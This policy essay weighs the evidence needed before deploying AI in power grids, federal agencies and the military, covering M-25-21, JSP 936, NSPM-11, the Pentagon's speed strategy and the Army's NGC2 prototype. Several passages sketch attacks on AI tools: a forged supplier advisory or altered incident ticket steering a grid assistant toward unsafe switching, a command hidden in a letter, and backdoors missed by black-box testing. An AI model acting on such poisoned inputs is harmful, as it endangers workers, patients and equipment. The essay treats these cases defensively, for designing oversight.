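The paper proposes five criteria for judging whether a security measure will be useful in real infrastructure. They can also outline an assurance case, the structured argument described earlier. Its main claim might be that using the assistant will not lead to a switching action that overloads equipment or endangers a person, even if an attacker has altered one of the assistant's reference documents. The table shows how far a grid operator could support each part of that claim today, at three levels of authority.

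| Criterion and claim | Read-only advice | Switching after approval | Automatic switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to containment: a bad action stops before it does damage | Yes, if timed drills confirm it | Yes for overloads, if a separate program checks each order | Only for overloads that the program can block |
| Explainability: staff can tell when to reject the advice | Partly | Partly | No, because nobody reads it in time |
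| Resistance to attack: a false document does not cause an unsafe action | Yes, if staff still make their usual checks | For overloads, but not for every danger | No |
| Supply chain: each document and model is the approved version | Yes, but an approved version may be wrong | The same | The same |
| Incident response: staff can remove the assistant and carry on | Yes, if they practise | Yes, if they practise | Doubtful once staff stop switching by hand |

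For read-only advice, most of the evidence comes from outside the model. An engineer can inspect the network to confirm that the assistant has no connection to the switches. Before opening line A, staff would also run the calculation that control rooms already use to predict the current on each line. With the correct limit of 900 amperes, it would show that the assistant's plan overloads line B. This check works only if the limit comes from the company's own measurements or design records, because the figure in the supplier's advisory is false.

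The operator should also check that staff don't skip the calculation once they trust the assistant, for example by planting errors in its advice during training exercises. If staff caught all of 59 planted errors, the operator could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20 under those conditions. Staff are more alert in an exercise than on a night shift, so they would probably miss more errors in real operation.

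Explanations are harder to rely on, because the assistant could cite the forged advisory as support, just as a medical tool could cite a forged guideline. The assistant would help more by telling the engineer that the advisory's figure of 1,200 amperes conflicts with the 900 in the company's records. Thapa and colleagues list dependable detection of conflicts and out-of-date sources among the problems researchers have yet to solve.

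A digital signature added when the company approves the advisory would not help either, if the attacker had already altered it at the supplier.

If the assistant also prepares the switching order and an engineer only has to approve it, the calculation should run automatically and block any order that would overload a line. This protects the grid even if the engineer approves everything, but it does not protect people. Suppose a crew is repairing a line, and an attacker changes the incident ticket to say that the work is finished. Switching the line back on would break no electrical limit but could kill the crew. The assistant should therefore never prepare an order to energise a line that is out for repair, and staff should keep confirming by telephone that the crew has left. The claim is reasonable for a short list of other actions that staff can easily reverse.

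Automatic switching fails because nobody is there to make the telephone call. If the assistant could switch something every ten seconds, it could also carry out 78 actions in the 13 minutes that the staff needed to contain one. A program that blocks overloads would stop some of them, but the operator would have to anticipate every other kind of harm and write a rule for it. The grid has little need to take this risk for speed, because conventional equipment already uses fixed rules to reconnect lines automatically after lightning strikes. An operator might still justify AI for a narrower task, such as adjusting a battery's output within limits that a monitor enforces.

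This agrees with the paper's conclusion that bounded deployment should be the default for dangerous or irreversible actions. In the paper, bounded deployment means giving an AI limited authority and limited connections, with a way to undo what it does.

Even the argument for letting AI give read-only advice considers only one control room, but a single forged advisory could mislead every grid operator that receives it. Thapa and colleagues found little evidence about how AI failures spread between systems. Only 23 of their sources covered this, compared with 157 on the new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders. A regulator would have to collect the missing information, starting with a list of which operators share which models and documents.

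### Operators' objections

Strand agrees with nearly everything the OT Cyber Coalition recommends, but says operators needed the advice 15 or 20 years ago. He thinks people who write such guidance often don't understand how hard it is to follow in a plant that can't stop. Many operators keep old equipment running safely with complicated workarounds, and they may be unable to divide up the network or replace unsupported systems without interrupting service.

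Requiring every plant to modernise before it used any AI would effectively ban AI at many of them. But if a controller accepts any command that reaches it, and nobody can isolate it, an AI should only receive copies of the controller's data. This arrangement requires little change to the controller.

Cost is a more serious problem for small utilities. CSET's workshop report, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, found that differences in resources strongly affect whether infrastructure providers can adopt AI and manage its risks. Suppose the evidence for one tool costs $200,000 to produce. A utility with a million customers would pay 20 cents per customer, while one with 5,000 would pay $40. If regulators demanded the same evidence from both, the small utility would probably go without the tool or ignore the rule. Utilities with similar equipment could share the cost of testing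 the tool, though each would still have to check its own connections and rehearse with its own staff.

The requirement for a fallback is also hard to meet. The coalition's report cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Most of the others would realistically have to fall back on the conventional automation they use now, so they should keep it installed and maintained after the AI takes over, even though this reduces the savings. *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* (Geller, 2026) reports that in November a trade group for infrastructure operators urged chief executives to test how well their companies respond and recover. Such a test can include a week without the company's AI supplier.

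Industry, too, argues that defenders need AI because attackers have it. More than 100 technology, security and financial firms signed an open letter asking governments and AI companies to give infrastructure operators wider access to defensive AI, according to IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). Security firms would gain customers from wider access. IANS's own experts say operators will also need trained staff and better basic security to use such tools.

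Defensive AI needs the same distinction between advice and action as the grid assistant. A tool that studies copies of network traffic and alerts staff to an intruder can do limited harm if it is wrong, so a utility could start using it quickly. A tool that blocks traffic on its own is controlling the plant, and if it mistook an unusual command for an attack, it could stop an engineer from closing a valve during an emergency. Thapa and colleagues expect defensive AI in infrastructure to meet strict requirements for timing and false alarms that attackers don't face. A utility could let the tool block connections to its office network automatically but require a person's approval before it cuts off anything that runs a pump.

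## Government and the military: what must be shown before use

An American federal agency can't run a new computer system until a senior official signs an authorisation to operate. The official accepts whatever risk remains by signing it. A power company, by comparison, needs no approval from outside the company to connect an AI tool to its office network.

### What the official signs

The agency first rates how much harm would follow if the system leaked its data, stopped working or let someone alter its records. The rating determines which security controls the agency must apply from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, and an assessor checks whether they work. The authorising official then receives a plan describing the system and its protections, the assessor's report, and a list of unfixed weaknesses with a repair date for each.

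Suppose an assessor finds that the records system at a veterans' hospital deletes its logs after 30 days, when the rules require a year. The authorising official can refuse to sign, sign on condition that the hospital adds storage by March, or decide that the flaw is tolerable. Under the federal policy Circular A-130, signing means accepting risk to individuals and the nation as well as to the agency. An authorised system can therefore have known flaws, just as a medical device can, but the signature identifies a person who knew about them and chose to go ahead.

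The usual complaint about security approval is that it takes too long. KPMG, a consultancy, writes that gathering evidence by hand and assembling paper packages added months of delay while threats changed by the hour. The Pentagon is replacing its process with a more automated one that checks controls continuously. That should also improve security, because a package that takes six months to approve may describe a system that has since changed. But automation works best on questions such as whether a server has the latest patch, and it can't settle whether a language model will obey a command hidden in a veteran's letter.

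### "High-impact" AI in civilian agencies

Federal agencies need a separate approval for how they use AI. The rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to adopt AI faster but to apply minimum safeguards wherever it is "high-impact". AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, with or without human oversight. The memorandum lists many uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, moving vehicles and running safety-critical parts of infrastructure.

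| Minimum practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for the results expected in real conditions, and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and likely effects; have someone in the agency who did not develop the AI review it; get a signature accepting the risk |
| Monitoring | Look for declining performance, security problems and changes in the AI or its surroundings |
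| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage its risks |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Give people affected a timely human review, where appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. These requirements are stricter than any an American hospital or waterworks faces when buying an AI tool that is not a medical device. But they are much easier to satisfy than they look, because an agency that can't inspect a rented model may test it by sending it questions and observing the answers, which could easily miss a backdoor.

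The phrase "principal basis" is also open to interpretation. A hospital can argue that its ranking tool is not high-impact because nurses decide which patient to see first and the AI's ranking is only one consideration. It has to make that case in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule it. The officer should ask how often nurses depart from the ranking, because if they almost never do, the ranking is the principal basis for their decisions.

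Vought gives attackers little attention. He lists deliberate manipulation among the causes of risk, but none of the seven practices requires anyone to attack the AI before use, and his definition of risk leaves out the security of the data that trains or feeds it. The memorandum leaves system security to the authorisation to operate. At the veterans' hospital, a security assessor might therefore confirm that the logins, encryption and logs are in order, and the AI office might confirm that the tool ranks ordinary patients well. Both could sign without anyone having tested the tool with a malicious letter. The agency can close this gap cheaply by ordering one adversarial test and giving the results to both officials.

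Pilot projects are exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. The memorandum doesn't set a maximum number of people or months. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system in writing if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The first ground is sensible, since a slow review could itself hurt patients. The second is looser because it applies whether or not the operation's benefit exceeds the harm. But the officer can't delegate the decision, must renew it every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also normally has to publish a summary, which will probably lead officers to grant fewer waivers because they expect to defend them in public.

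### Defence rules in London and Washington

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its minimum practices. Military AI has its own rules.

Britain's rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer to ensure that its AI meets these principles. The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system, which fits the safety cases that British forces already write for their equipment. But JSP 936 is an internal instruction, so the ministry that wants the AI also interprets the rules and can rewrite them without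 a vote in Parliament.

American policy requires similar qualities. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, orders defence and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI but still requires them to demand assurance from suppliers. It gave officials until 3 October to draw up basic security practices and standard testing methods for AI and submit both for review. It also defines AI security as protecting the whole stack, from chips and cloud services to data and applications.

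One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or enemy can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This would stop a provider from silently swapping a tested model for an untested one. It could also stop a provider from cutting off an intruder who had taken over a military account, so the military would need its own staff who could do so within minutes.

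A week later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) made agency heads accountable for defending their national security systems. NIST's standards are now the minimum for these systems unless a committee of senior officials decides otherwise. Critics of the June policy have focused on civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses NSPM-11 of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

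### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Department of War's January strategy is blunter than either memorandum, but it contains a reasonable argument about learning. Commercial models improve so quickly that a year-long approval process leaves soldiers with a model several generations old, which may be easier to manipulate as well as less capable. Office reviews also can't reproduce field conditions such as mud, broken radios and frightened users. The department would rather give soldiers new tools, hear about problems within days and send out corrections faster than an enemy can adapt.

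The strategy directs officials to get the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. But evidence gathered about one model is less reliable for its replacement. Suppose a supplier releases a model every 60 days, soldiers receive each one after 30 days, and outside testers need 42 days from release to attack it properly. Soldiers would then spend 12 days in every 60, a fifth of their time, using a model whose security tests had not finished. That may be acceptable for a tool that summarises reports, but the strategy also includes a project to develop agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

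The strategy creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board to get past the testing and approvals that the department regards as obstacles. The board can waive any requirement not in a statute. A civilian agency's chief AI officer must assess the particular system's risks before waiving a safeguard, but the strategy sets no such condition for the board. The board presumably can't waive a president's order, so the minimum in NSPM-12 should still apply.

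Incentives are also a problem. The department ranks its AI projects by speed and impact, and it may cut funding for exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. An officer who delays a launch to fix a security flaw will immediately look worse on speed, while the benefit of the fix may never be visible. If the monthly reports also listed each project's unrepaired weaknesses, the people responsible for speed would at least have to explain them.

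The pace has not slowed. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that new guidance came exactly two months after Defence Secretary Hegseth proposed the command.

### The argument from nuclear safety

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that this kind of reasoning has history backwards. During the Cold War the United States was in a much clearer arms race, and its engineers responded by working out how much risk was tolerable. The paper's main example is Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and thought President Truman was right to use atomic bombs against Japan. Starr nevertheless proposed strict limits for nuclear power. The upper limit was about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life.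 Designers were to aim for one in 100 million. (The paper equates the second figure with 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but it comes to 0.01.)

Khlaaf and Myers West hold that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, must meet the thresholds that already apply to defence and safety-critical systems. They accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the methods that originally defined them. This could also weaken safety outside the armed forces, because civilian engineers often adopt military safety standards.

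If 100,000 soldiers relied on an AI command system, Starr's upper limit would allow it to cause ten deaths a year, and his design target would allow one death in 1,000 years. By the rule used earlier for testing, showing that the system met the upper limit would take about 30,000 soldier-years without a death, or two large divisions using it for a year. That estimate assumes that deaths are independent, but one wrong map reference can kill a whole platoon. It also assumes that training resembles war, in which an enemy tries to cause errors. Showing that the system met the design target would take 300 million soldier-years. Nobody could produce that evidence for a foundation model with nothing around it to limit the harm.

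But Starr set these limits for people living near a power station in peacetime. Soldiers in battle face far greater risks, and a slow command system can kill them too. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They are right that an average can mislead, because an enemy who finds an AI's weakness can trigger the same mistake in every unit at once. Yet ignoring human errors could leave troops with the more dangerous method. A fairer requirement would be that the AI do better than current practice and that a separate limit cap the damage if an enemy takes control of it.

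Their political argument is stronger. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate a risk and leave society to decide whether to accept it. By that standard, an AI company should not decide how many soldiers or civilians its product may endanger. This objection is weaker against the Pentagon's policy, because an elected president and his appointed secretary chose it. But the strategy ranks the risk of delay above the risk of imperfect alignment and gives no estimate of either, so voters and members of Congress can't tell how much risk they are being asked to accept.

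### What Congress has required

Congress has used its annual defence bill to ask for more evidence. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) summarises a provision that became law on 18 December 2025. The provision gave the department 180 days to write a cybersecurity policy for its AI and required a report on threats and defences by 31 August 2026. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the next section calls for a security framework for AI that the department buys, with requirements that take account of both costs and benefits.

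Lawfare says Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree on cybersecurity, since Hegseth's own definition of responsible AI includes using it securely. But it says the department might carry out another provision, a framework for assessing AI models, with less attention to safety than the text suggests. The Institute for Law & AI lists a section on waivers for autonomous weapons among the act's notable provisions.

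But the same act also requires a faster review for products seeking an authorisation to operate, AFCEA reports. For the following year, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models rapidly. Incident reporting and rapid deployment are compatible if the department learns from the reports before it deploys the next model.

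Writing good rules also takes expertise that the armed forces may be losing. Tech Policy Press's *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* points out that the Army only licenses the Maven Smart System from Palantir. Licensing is convenient, but it gives the Army less reason to develop staff who understand the system well enough to judge its risks.

### The Army's prototype command network

The best-documented test of fielding a system first and fixing it later is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that gives soldiers and commanders a shared, live picture of the battlefield. In July 2025 the Army gave the defence company Anduril a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. An Anduril manager told Washington Technology that the company was not waiting for "some sort of perfect system" before rolling it out (*Army to test next-gen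 C2 prototype for the second time*, 2025).

On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, wrote an internal memo that called for treating it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought an enemy could probably gain lasting access undetected. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports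 that he also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

These findings concerned failures of access control, logging and supplier checks, not the behaviour of an AI model. An authorisation to operate is meant to catch such failures.

Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that normal development had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That may be true, but a network can still be insecure because of how its parts are connected. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo had helped the Army rank and reduce the weaknesses. All three had an interest in the programme's success, but the speed of the response supports their account that this was a working review and not a scandal.

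By the following summer the Army had changed how it admitted software. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the network, and that the Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically. This account comes from Army officials speaking to invited reporters, but the changes it describes address several of the memo's specific complaints. In the same exercise, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and some kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. The whiteboards would be worth keeping as a backup for such outages.

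Whether the early fielding was a failure depends on what the Army exposed to the flaws. Testing an unfinished network on a training range is a legitimate way to find problems, and commanders learned things there that they could not have learned from any office review. For example, soldiers had to keep typing long passwords in moving vehicles while wearing combat gloves, so the vendors redesigned the login. A prototype with dummy data, no connection to other networks and a person checking every firing order could have many security flaws without endangering anyone.

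The missing logs are harder to excuse. They made the test less useful, because testers can't learn how people misuse a system that records nothing. Without a record of who did what, nobody could rule out an earlier break-in, even after engineers repaired the system. If an intruder copied the division's plans in August, closing the hole in October would not recover the plans or necessarily remove the intruder. If the prototype held real classified information, running it in that state failed the test of evidence, even if no spy ever saw the information. The Army could have avoided most of this by switching on logs and access controls before it loaded any real data, and by rebuilding the system from clean software afterwards. Chiulli's warning is also less useful if it came after soldiers had begun using the system with real data and live guns. Anduril announced on 30 September that soldiers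 had used the system to fire 26 live howitzer missions in Colorado.

A test also needs an end. The Army plans to have NGC2 in 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, according to *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army's Battlefield Network Modernization Effort* (Edwards, 2026). Congress's auditors found in August that the Army had not said which units would get the system in which year, or what it would cost over its lifetime. The department accepted their recommendations and said it now had a schedule. It should attach security conditions to that schedule, so that a third division receives the network only after attackers hired by the Army have failed to move from one application to another. Otherwise, soldiers could come to depend on the system before anyone has decided the trial is over.

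### Who may accept the risk

The official who authorises an AI system is seldom the person it will hurt. M-25-21 places the decision to accept the system's risk at the lowest appropriate level and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the results of the work. That person understands the work best but also gains most from launching on time. The independent reviewer comes from the same agency and can raise concerns but cannot stop the launch.

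This is tolerable when the harm can be reversed. Someone who loses a benefit payment through an AI's mistake can appeal to a human and get the money back. But if a tampered tool moves a patient to the bottom of the list and the patient dies of a heart attack, no appeal can undo the harm, and the patient probably never knew the tool existed. When the harm is irreversible, someone more senior who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date should make the decision. When many agencies share a risk because they all rent the same model, OMB or another body that can see the total risk should decide.

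Soldiers in a volunteer army have agreed to face danger, but they don't choose their software and can't refuse to use it. MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, partly addresses this by requiring a representative of the equipment's users to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. This gives the people exposed to the risk a say in the decision, although they don't each consent individually. For NGC2, an officer from the division that will carry the tablets could be that representative, provided the officer sees the full list of unrepaired flaws and not just a demonstration.

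Citizens can consent only through their representatives, who need to know what they are approving. Civilian agencies can publish their waivers. Publishing a list of military weaknesses would help the enemy, but the armed forces can show the list to the congressional committees in closed session, with the name of the person who accepted each weakness.

Civilians in the country where the weapons land have no vote or representative in the approval process, and officials in Washington or London cannot accept a risk on their behalf. The laws of war protect these civilians by requiring an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A commander who knew that an enemy could alter an AI's list of targets, and who ordered a strike without checking the list against another source, would find it hard to argue that he had met this requirement.
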